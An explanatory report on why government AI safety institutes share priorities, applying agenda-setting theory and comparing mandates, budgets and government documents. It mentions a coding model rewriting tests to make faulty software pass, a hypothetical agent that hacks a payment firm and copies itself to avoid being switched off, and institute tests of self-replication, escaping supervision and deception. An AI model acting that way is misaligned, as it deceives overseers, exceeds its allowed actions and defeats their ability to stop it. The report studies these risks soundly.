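# Why government AI safety agendas converge on a few catastrophic risks

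## AI safety institutes and the idea of a policy agenda

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by early 2025 about a dozen governments had set one up or promised to. The institutes' stated priorities are much the same: AI systems that help people make biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks, and the possible loss of human control over the systems themselves. The institutes spend less time, or none, on many other harms from AI. Political scientists call the process that brings some problems before officials and leaves others out "agenda-setting". They have studied it for more than half a century, mostly in areas such as crime, nuclear power and health care.

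### What an institute does

Testing is the institutes' main work. An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that staff at the British institute ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, to avoid typing classified information into a company's model. They reason that a model's laboratory skills with one carry over to the other. Other tests measure how well a model carries out long strings of actions on its own, how easily a user can strip out its safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and whether it can talk people into changing their beliefs. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. It does not certify any of them as safe. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluation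 was not yet strong enough to rule out every risk.

The institutes also research better tests and ways to make models safer, and they pass information between companies, ministries and foreign counterparts. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) adds another task, drafting technical standards, which companies in most countries are free to ignore.

Most institutes have no power to regulate, so they cannot force a company to hand over a model, delay a launch or fix a fault. The British institute gets access to models through a promise that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, obtained from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023. Early on, officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request. Such a weak arrangement is understandable,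 because most of the leading companies are American, which gives British law little hold on them, and Sunak's government favoured light regulation anyway. Araujo and colleagues add that existing agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own sectors, which leaves a specialist body free to follow the most advanced models. Still, an institute that relies on companies for access has some reason to avoid tests they would resent, and critics worry that closeness to industry will undermine the institutes' impartiality.

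The European Union is the exception. Its AI Office does much of what an institute does and also enforces the EU's AI Act. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of six such bodies, argued that the Office is not an AI safety institute.

### From one taskforce to a network

AI safety institutes originated in Britain. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, patterned on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the Bletchley Park summit. The United States placed its own institute inside its standards agency, NIST, with $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave and think the British process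 heavily influenced all of them.

Singapore repurposed its Digital Trust Centre as its safety institute, and Canada and France announced bodies of their own. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link the institutes in an international network. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, lists India, Germany, Brazil and Israel in a later group. By then, governments' priorities had shifted. The Paris summit of February 2025 gave safety only a minor place, and in the same month Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute.

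This lineage matters for explaining why governments share an agenda. If a dozen governments had each examined AI independently and arrived at the same list of dangers, their agreement would be decent evidence that the list is sensible. The agreement is much weaker evidence if eleven of them had already seen the twelfth's list.

### Misuse, misalignment and present-day harms

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments attributed the substantial risks of advanced AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". These correspond to two of the three classes of harm relevant here.

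Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when someone with little training gets a chatbot to walk them through growing a dangerous virus. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In a small case, a coding model told to make faulty software pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. In the extreme case, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system. Present-day harms are those already occurring at scale, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and privacy violations. For example, a hiring program might learn from a firm's past decisions to mark down women who apply.

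The classes overlap because they sort harms by different principles. Misuse and misalignment are defined by whose intention lies behind the harm, while "present-day" refers to when it happens. Fraud with a cloned voice is both misuse and a present-day harm. A harder case involves an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself as well as answer questions. Suppose a criminal sets an agent to steal card details from one online shop. The agent finds the shop well defended, so it breaks into the payment firm that serves thousands of shops and copies itself onto that firm's servers so that nobody can switch it off before it finishes. This is misuse, because the criminal wanted a theft. It is also misalignment, and a step towards loss of control, because nobody wanted the agent to attack the payment firm or copy itself. And it is a present-day harm, because the cardholders experience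 ordinary fraud.

An institute could classify this case under any of the three headings, and its choice would determine which team got the work and which budget line grew. Some of the agreement and disagreement between institutes may result from how they classify cases.

### Why attention is scarce

An agenda is the short list of problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. It has to be short because, as Signé (2026) observes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, policymakers at every level face far more problems than their attention and resources can cover. Attention is the tighter limit, since a ministry can borrow money and hire staff, but a minister can still read only one brief at a time.

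Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe how governments leave most issues to communities of specialists, who can work on thousands of them at once, out of the public eye. Congress and the presidency, or their equivalents elsewhere, take up a few at a time, and large policy changes usually happen at that level.

Public worry about a problem does not by itself put it on the policy agenda. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) distinguished the "systemic agenda", every controversy that a community regards as a legitimate public concern, from the "institutional agenda", the concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon added the decision agenda, the items on which officials are about to decide. Britain's proposed AI law shows how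 an issue can reach one agenda without reaching the next. General unease about AI was widespread by 2023. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and its victory made the matter official business. In January 2025, TIME noted that no such rules had yet appeared in Parliament.

Many problems never reach the policy agenda. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019), which applied this literature to AI risk four years before Bletchley, gives three conditions for a policy problem: the public finds the situation intolerable, government can do something about it, and people accept that government should. Failure to meet the last condition can hold an issue back for decades, as it did with federal aid to schools in the United States. Cobb and Elder add that officials give priority to older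 items, those they have handled before or never settled, and that groups with money and standing get a hearing sooner than groups without.

The advantage of older items helps explain the institutes' agendas. Governments had agencies for biological weapons and hacking long before chatbots existed, so officials were already in place to handle the AI versions of those dangers. No such agencies existed for loss of control, so this argument explains its place on the institutes' list less well than that of any other item.

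### Streams and bursts

Kingdon wanted to know why an idea gets its chance at one moment rather than five years earlier. He described three streams of activity that run more or less independently (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*), and rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, ask for solutions and pick the best.

In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that calls for action. Their attention shifts suddenly, often after a disaster, and does not track any objective measure of importance. The policy stream moves more slowly, as researchers, civil servants and interest groups propose, criticise and revise ideas for years. The ideas that survive tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable to experts, voters and elected politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from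 organised interests and the national mood, and it determines whether the people in charge want to act. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, usually for a short time that Kingdon called a window. Policy entrepreneurs, who put their own time, money or reputation into promoting a favourite solution, bring the streams together.

As a result, solutions often exist before the problems they end up solving. When the British government announced its taskforce in April 2023, for example, it presented the money as a way to help the country build and adopt safe AI. The following month, according to TIME, Sunak surprised the visiting company heads by asking why they had signed a statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By November the taskforce had become an institute for testing models for dangers. The government had mentioned safety from the beginning, so this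 was a change of emphasis, but a funded team with access to Downing Street already existed when Sunak became interested in catastrophic risks.

Explanations like this are a little too easy to construct, because after any policy change someone can find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, and say that they came together. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis identified 334 articles published between 2014 and 2022 that applied the framework, and they repeat an older complaint that its users use the same terms but define them differently. To be useful as an explanation, the framework also has to account for issues that never reach the agenda, such as a harm with known victims and a workable remedy that no institute took up.

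Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, focused more on the pace of policy change. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy on most subjects barely changes for years. A settled group of specialists and interests controls the issue (a "policy monopoly"), protected by the issue's favourable public image. Then the image changes, newcomers get involved, and their interest attracts others. American nuclear power had this protection while people associated it with economic progress and expertise, and began to lose it when opponents led them to associate it with danger and environmental damage.

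Crime policy offers an example of such a burst. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that they cannot tell which of the three trends drove the others. Public attention later moved on, but the institutions that such a burst creates tend to stay, and they can fix the terms of policy for a long time afterwards. Governments created the first AI safety institutes within a few months of one another, at a time of unusual alarm. If the theory is right about them, the worries of 2023 may have outlasted that alarm simply because governments wrote them into the institutes' mandates and job descriptions.

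### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Why AI got official attention at all, why these particular AI risks got it, and whether they should have are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 largely explains why the heads of three AI companies were in Downing Street six months later, but it does little to explain why governments chose the risks they did. A chatbot used by millions could as easily have led ministers to focus on jobs, fraud or cheating in schools. An explanation of the choice has to identify something that differs between risks, such as a feature that biological weapons have and biased hiring lacks, or a group that pressed governments to address one risk and ignored the others.

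Whether the risks deserved their place on the agenda depends on how likely they are, how bad they would be, and how much a government could do about them. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that problems do not win attention simply because they are important, so a risk's place on the agenda is poor evidence that it is grave. Lobbying and frightening anecdotes may have helped put it there, but that is equally poor evidence that it is trivial. Anti-smoking campaigners, for example, used emotional appeals and were right about lung cancer.

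The institutes may work on these risks because they are the worst ones, and nothing in the research on agendas rules this out. The severity of the risks would then both explain and justify the choice. But this explanation requires that officials could tell in 2023 which risks were worst and that they acted on that knowledge. If they did, their lists should change when the evidence does, and a list that stayed the same would count against the explanation.

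## How far the institutes' priorities converge

The institutes' lists of priorities have changed since 2023, but not all in the same direction. In 2024 the American and British institutes were both concerned about loss of control. The mandate of the body that replaced the American institute does not mention loss of control, while British ministers are considering legal protections against it. So it makes sense to check how far the institutes' priorities match before explaining why they do.

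Institutes can resemble one another in the topics they name, the weight they give each topic, and how they spend their money. Suppose two institutes both name biological weapons and cyberattack, but one employs thirty biologists and two hackers while the other employs two biologists and thirty hackers. They name the same topics but give them very different weights. If each divides its budget in proportion to its staff, and the first has fifteen times the budget of the second, both spend the same amount on cyberattack.

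### What each body has on its list

The British list is the longest that any institute treats as its own research programme. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists six areas of risk, two of which are cyber misuse and criminal misuse. A third, "dual-use science", is scientific help that could serve a weapon as well as a medicine, which in practice means chemistry and biology. "Autonomous systems" covers loss of control, "human influence" covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, and "societal resilience" covers the effects of a whole society coming to depend on AI.

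When choosing a risk, the institute weighs whether the harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is the right one to work on solutions. The second criterion excludes many risks. For example, a hiring program that marks down women does badly on it, however many women it harms, because such a program doesn't need advanced AI.

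The American body has had three names in three years: the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (from 2025), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre remains part of NIST, and in June 2026 no statute had yet established it. That month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law under a fourth name.

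NIST's mandate page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Much of the rest concerns foreign rivals. The centre is to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them, and report on the state of international competition. It is also to defend American companies against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. The page does not mention bias, privacy or jobs.

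In the European Union the nearest thing to an institute's list is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter for the most advanced models, on the assumption that it would apply to between five and fifteen companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four "systemic risks":

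- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

A company that signs the Code must always consider these four risks. It must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives a much longer list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A risk from this longer list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The British filter is similar, and both make it harder for harms that older or weaker systems can already cause to qualify.

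"Systemic risk" need not mean only the four risks that are compulsory under the Code. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an academic classification from when the Code was being prepared, includes control, but also democracy, discrimination and the economy. The EU's agenda also extends beyond the Code. As Araujo and colleagues point out, the AI Office regulates the entire European AI market, so discrimination can be within its remit without being one of the compulsory four.

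Evidence about the other members of the network is older and thinner. In 2024 CFG found that the Japanese, British and American institutes and the EU's AI Office had all voiced concern about chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and loss of control. Singapore's programme included "content assurance", research on tracing where AI-generated content came from, which bears most directly on deepfakes. CFG also thought that Singapore and the EU had wider remits than the others and had to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption.

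Canada, South Korea and Australia had published too little detail in 2024 for CFG to compare them. France had an evaluation centre, but Araujo and colleagues judged that French policy put innovation ahead of safety, and they suggested that a second wave of institutes, including some in developing countries, might do the same. In India, the people discussing a possible institute accepted that safety mattered but cared most about what AI would do for health, education and agriculture. These plans are two years old and may have changed. Australia and the British AI Security Institute agreed in May 2026 to work together on evaluation methods and share their findings.

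The table shows how each body treats eight topics. "Main" means the body includes the topic among its priority risks, and "minor" means the topic appears lower down, as an example or a sub-heading. A dash means the topic is absent, and a question mark means its status is unclear from the 2024 comparisons.

| Body and date | Cyber | CBRN | Loss of control | Manipulation | Bias | Deepfakes | Jobs | Privacy |
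|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 | main | main | main | main | – | minor | minor | – |
| United States, 2026 | main | main | – | minor | – | – | – | – |
| EU Code, final text | main | main | main | main | minor | minor | – | minor |
| Japan, 2024 | main | main | main | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Singapore, 2024 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | minor | ? | ? |

The table omits Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia because the 2024 comparisons cover their tasks and budgets but include almost nothing about which risks they would study. A few of the other entries are debatable. "Malign foreign influence" counts as manipulation here, although the American mandate covers it only in foreign systems. Britain is marked "minor" for deepfakes because of its plans to test whether models help criminals impersonate people in sound and video. The EU's "economic security" might include jobs,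 but it is too vague to count.

### Scoring the overlap

The Jaccard index is a simple measure of how far two bodies agree on topics. It is the number of topics both bodies name divided by the number that at least one names. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. If one body names CBRN and cyberattack, and another names those two plus loss of control and manipulation, they share two topics out of four and score 0.5.

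Those are the actual main topics of the United States and the EU, so they score 0.5. Britain and the United States also score 0.5, while Britain and the EU score 4/4 = 1.

The European list includes both American topics and two others. The score of 0.5 is the highest possible for lists of two and four topics, so it understates how far the Americans and Europeans agree. Japan's 2024 list has three topics, including both American ones, and every topic known to be on it is also on the European list.

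Some agreement would arise by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four topics out of eight, so two bodies that each picked four at random would produce identical lists once in 70 tries and score about 0.36 on average. The match between Britain and the EU is therefore unlikely to be an accident. The American match is weaker evidence. Six of the 28 possible pairs of topics fall entirely within the European four, so a random pair would fit the European list as well as the American pair does more than a fifth of the time. The lists may also match because the bodies did not choose independently. The EU Code's drafters had seen other lists, and say they took "international approaches" into account when they settled on their four risks.

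The scores also depend on how much of each document counts. With the minor topics included, Britain names six of the eight and the EU seven. They share five and together cover all eight, so their score falls from 1 to 5/8, or about 0.63. Britain and the United States stay at 0.5, because they now share three topics out of six. The EU and the United States drop to 3/7, or 0.43. Britain and the EU now differ over bias, privacy and jobs, the same topics that critics accuse the institutes of neglecting.

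How much the institutes appear to agree also depends heavily on which topics are compared. The eight used here reflect what a European or an academic might expect to find on an AI agenda. They omit two subjects that matter a great deal in Washington, rival countries' models and the spread of American AI. Including them would give the American list of main topics four entries, only two of which Britain shares, and the score would fall to 2/6, or 0.33.

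### Emphasis

The score records whether a topic is on a body's list but doesn't measure how much work the body puts into it. The United States and Britain have diverged widely in how much work they put into topics.

In a March 2026 update, NIST (2026) gave five focus areas for the American centre: spreading the use of AI through the economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American systems, and protecting them from adversaries. The list does not include weapons or loss of control, although the centre began as an AI safety institute.

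When the centre does test models for dangerous abilities, though, it focuses on the familiar topics. The data company Scale AI signed a research agreement with it in February 2025 and asked which area of national security to start with. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This led to DualChem, published in October 2026, a set of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning how to make them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so a request for help with a synthesis might come from a student or from a poisoner. The test assesses "uplift", meaning how much a model's help improves what a novice can do. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about two-thirds. Even when a model recognised a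 question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.

The centre is now asking for public comments on a general guide to measuring uplift, and NIST has published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. These practices move the centre towards loss of control, which its mandate leaves out, so the mandate may already describe its work poorly.

British work leans much further towards loss of control. The research agenda describes eleven areas, of which six are areas of risk and the rest are teams working on testing methods and solutions. Three of the eleven deal mainly with loss of control, more than for any other danger. The autonomous systems team tests whether models could escape supervision, the control team looks for ways to contain a model whose aims cannot be trusted, and the alignment team works on giving models honest aims. One of the tests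 consists of 50 tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests as 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

Ministers have taken the same approach. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would look at using its cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. It also extended two pilot projects in which advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. The document is mostly about cyberattacks and loss of control, and it does not mention biology.

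That absence may be misleading. The British institute's agenda has a section for every area of risk except dual-use science, which a footnote says is too sensitive to describe. The US centre has stopped publishing its research altogether, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why. A count of public reports would therefore underrate the dangers that governments take most seriously, and outsiders cannot confidently correct it.

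The same difficulty arises when both institutes test the same models, as they have with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese systems with openly downloadable weights. The British AI Security Institute used them to estimate how soon the hacking skills of the best closed models become publicly available, and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Under the American centre's mandate, such tests are part of assessing adversaries' systems and the state of competition. Both governments' work falls under "cyber", but the British tests assess how dangerous the models are, while the American tests are also meant to show how good Chinese AI is.

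### The British exceptions

Britain's institute also departs most clearly from the narrow list. Its human influence team runs experiments on how AI systems persuade and deceive people, and published a large study of persuasion by chatbots in the journal *Science*. In one experiment, people and chatbots play a game by text message where a "detective" must work out whether another player is telling the truth about their gender. In June 2026 the team released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether a system admits to being an AI when asked. The team has also surveyed over a thousand people on whether chatbots should behave like humans. Most of the British respondents thought chatbots should not express emotions.

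The AI Security Institute's societal resilience team, which began work in 2025, focuses on risks even further removed from weapons and AI escaping human control. The institute says it created the team because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm, schools were struggling with AI tools that undermine learning, and AI agents could destabilise finance. The team also plans to study over-reliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. Separately, the institute has been exploring ways to combat AI-made child sexual abuse material.

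These harms are present-day or nearly so, which means the British institute does not work only on catastrophes. But part of its persuasion research also belongs to the narrow list. The agenda links the deception game to loss of control, since a system would need to be good at fooling people to escape supervision. The institute also has no team for discrimination or privacy.

### Money

The published budgets are not broken down by risk, so they do not show whether the institutes spend similarly on the same dangers. The total budgets differ greatly between institutes.

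CFG reported in 2024 that the British government had promised to keep its institute's annual funding at that year's level until 2030. The American centre gets $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British figure, implying a British budget of some $80 million. Canada, a much smaller country than the United States, promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is not far short of the American sum. The EU's AI Office began with €46.5 million moved from existing budgets. Singapore's S$50 million dates from 2022, when the Digital Trust Centre was not yet a safety institute, and the Japanese and French figures were unclear in 2024.

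The June 2026 bill would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The centre had no permanent director by November. The American government spends more than $10 million on these risks, however. The centre leads only unclassified tests, and it works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, which have their own laboratories and budgets.

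Grants provide a little more evidence of priorities. Britain's institute has put together over £15 million for outside research into solutions, and techUK (2025), a trade association, reports that a Challenge Fund launched in March 2025 targets research on preventing criminal and scientific misuse. Both suggest a focus on the narrow list of risks, though neither is large compared with the institute's own budget.

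### What the rest of government writes about

The institutes' priorities would need no special explanation if every part of government were preoccupied with weapons, cyberattack and rogue AI. The best evidence on this comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). It covers 684 US federal documents on AI dated between January 2020 and January 2026, including laws, bills that never passed, executive orders and agency guidance. Hung and colleagues recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it covered the risk in detail, which meant describing actual measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

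| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Cyberattack, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
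| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

Federal officials and legislators write about privacy and fraud more often than about cyberattack and weapons, which are counted as one category. They write about discrimination somewhat less often, but when they do, they go into detail just as frequently. So government in general does not share the institutes' lack of interest in privacy and discrimination, at least in Washington.

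By contrast, only seven of the 684 documents cover inequality and worsening employment in detail, and the authors find that most social, economic and environmental risks get similarly little coverage. Any explanation for why the institutes don't address jobs probably has to apply to Congress and the ministries too. Hung and colleagues suggest that agreement on such harms is hard to reach because they involve disputes over values and over who gets what.

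The most striking row is the one for AI that pursues its own goals, which appears in 38 documents, the same number as environmental harm. Yet the British institute has three teams working on it, and it is one of the four subjects the EU makes compulsory. Here the institutes have taken up something the rest of government had mostly ignored, at least up to January 2026, when the collection ends, rather than narrowing a wider government agenda.

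The counts have several limitations. Hung and colleagues used the AGORA archive, which leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against workplace discrimination. The figures for privacy and discrimination are therefore probably too low, which would make the real contrast with the institutes stronger. Bills that never passed count as much as laws. A language model classified the texts after being compared with human reviewers on only six documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to find coverage where a text merely sounds like governance. This would inflate every row, and nobody knows whether it inflates them equally.

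The map covers about a thousand documents and ranks attacks on AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency highest. An earlier pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 950. But all of these studies draw on the same mostly American archive, so they cannot confirm one another, and they provide little evidence about Britain, Europe or Asia.

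One would also expect hundreds of documents from a whole government to be broader than the programme of one small technical body. Comparing the institutes with other specialist agencies of their size would be fairer, but no such study was available for this report.

### Which claim survives

If convergence means growing similarity, the record since 2024 is mixed. That year, four of the leading bodies, including the American one, had voiced the same three concerns, and the American institute was also researching how to detect deepfakes. Its current mandate includes neither loss of control nor deepfakes. British and EU priorities match closely, though partly because the EU's drafters looked at what others had done. The evidence fits early similarity followed by American drift better than it fits convergence.

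The evidence supports only a limited claim of convergence on topics. Britain, the United States and the EU all give priority to cyberattack and to chemical and biological weapons. Britain and the EU also prioritise loss of control and manipulation. None of the three gives priority to bias, privacy, jobs or deepfakes, although Britain and the EU include some of these as lesser concerns. Japan fitted this pattern in 2024, but the evidence on the other members is too old or too slight to tell whether they do. Britain and the United States clearly differ in emphasis, and spending cannot be compared because no government has published its spending by risk.

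An explanation has to account for which risks are on the list, as well as why the list is short. Cyberattack and weapons stayed on the American list through a change of president and two changes of name, but loss of control was dropped. Privacy and discrimination have no team at the institutes, although they have plenty of advocates elsewhere in the American government.

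## What makes a risk vivid, and what vividness explains

One possible reason for the institutes' choices is that some risks are more vivid than others, meaning they are easier to picture as a single dreadful event with an identifiable cause. Most people can imagine an engineered plague. It is harder to imagine ten thousand job applications that a program scored slightly too low, although the people who missed out on the jobs are just as real. If vividness drives official attention, that would explain why biological weapons are on the institutes' lists and biased hiring is not.

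Vividness is separate from probability and from severity, which is how much harm an event would do. Plane crashes are vivid but kill few people in most years. Heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more, as Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* points out, but one at a time and in different places. Vividness is also separate from novelty, since plane crashes are vivid but not new.

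An epidemic started with an AI system's help would be vivid, severe and new, and nobody knows how probable it is. An official who gives it priority could be responding to any of these features. Testing whether vividness influences priorities therefore requires some risks that are vivid but less severe, or severe but less vivid.

### How a picture becomes a priority

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied it to government. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) repeats their example that seeing a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of the danger more than reading about a fire in the newspaper. Similarly, more people insure against earthquakes just after one, and the number falls as memories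 fade.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that imagination could shape judgments of risk as memory does. For example, people planning an expedition judge its danger by how easily they can think of things going wrong. This matters for AI because officials in 2023 could imagine many disasters but had few past ones to recall.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in the ratings. Dread is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many at once. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate it. Dread is close to vividness, but it also partly reflects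 severity, since a worse outcome usually frightens people more.

Sunstein's own contribution is the idea of probability neglect. Suppose someone would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. The average loss is only 90 cents, so this person is very cautious, but that is not in itself a mistake. If the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, the average loss is less than one cent, and the payment ought to fall too. A person who still pays $100 is ignoring the probability. Sunstein argues that people come close to doing this when an outcome arouses strong emotion. After a plane crash, for example, some people refuse to fly even though they admit that the danger is tiny. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) uses the same idea to explain why people often fear terrorism more than statistically larger risks.

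Government agencies can make this mistake too, by spending heavily for little gain or by overlooking real risks that arouse no feeling. But Sunstein adds that concentrating on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can put a number on the probability. AI-enabled epidemics arguably meet that condition.

These mechanisms operate within one person's mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how a fear spreads between people. Someone voices it and others repeat it. Repetition makes the fear easier to recall, so it seems more plausible and still more people repeat it. Some do so because they know little about the subject and reasonably defer to people who seem to know more, and others do so to win approval or avoid blame. Activists, companies and officials sometimes start such a cascade on purpose. A cascade can stay within a small group, and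 it can be useful because it may bring a long-neglected problem to public attention.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, expects the opposite problem with the rarest disasters. In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery, but societies can learn from the experience and agree on rules. Nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that the public tends to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes, although it tends to worry more than they do about dangers it has lived through.

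Wiener considers this inability to learn from experience the best argument for precaution, better than uncertainty. He also warns that careless precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests reminding people of cases in which things went wrong, because this makes them far more likely to protect themselves.

The theories make different predictions about three AI risks. The bottom row of the table shows the institutes' actual priorities. The table has no row for cascades because that theory makes no predictions until we know who is repeating what.

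| | AI-enabled biological attack | Sexual deepfakes | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability, from memory | Low attention, unless past epidemics count | High attention | Low attention when the institutes began |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | High attention | Moderate attention | High attention |
| Probability neglect | High attention despite unknown odds | Little bearing, since the harm is already happening | High attention, if people believe the picture |
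| Tragedy of the uncommons | Experts worry more than the public | The public worries at least as much as experts | Experts worry more than the public |
| What the lists contain | Priority in Britain, the United States and the EU | Minor or absent | Priority in Britain and the EU, absent in the American mandate |

Dread matches the bottom row best, but two of the three risks where it matches are also the two that would do the most damage in the worst case.

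### Biological attack

In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI alongside hostile states and terrorism. McCallum warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026), but said that the outcome he feared had not yet happened. The speech was dramatic enough that Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, compared it to the script of a spy film.

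Eleven days later the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit body. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI and biosecurity. It gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose contribution is mostly computing, credits for using their models and technical help. The public share is roughly ten times the American centre's annual funding, though the announcement does not say how long the money has to last.

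So a harm that nobody has yet suffered attracted a large sum very quickly. The announcement doesn't estimate how likely an AI-enabled attack is, which could reflect either probability neglect or an inability to estimate the odds.

Officials also had evidence beyond a frightening picture. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the AI Security Institute found leading models ahead of its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes into cells, from start to finish. Anthropic later flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people had used its model Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, but it did not claim that any of them meant harm. This is modest evidence of a growing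 danger, and officials might act on it even if vividness had no effect on them.

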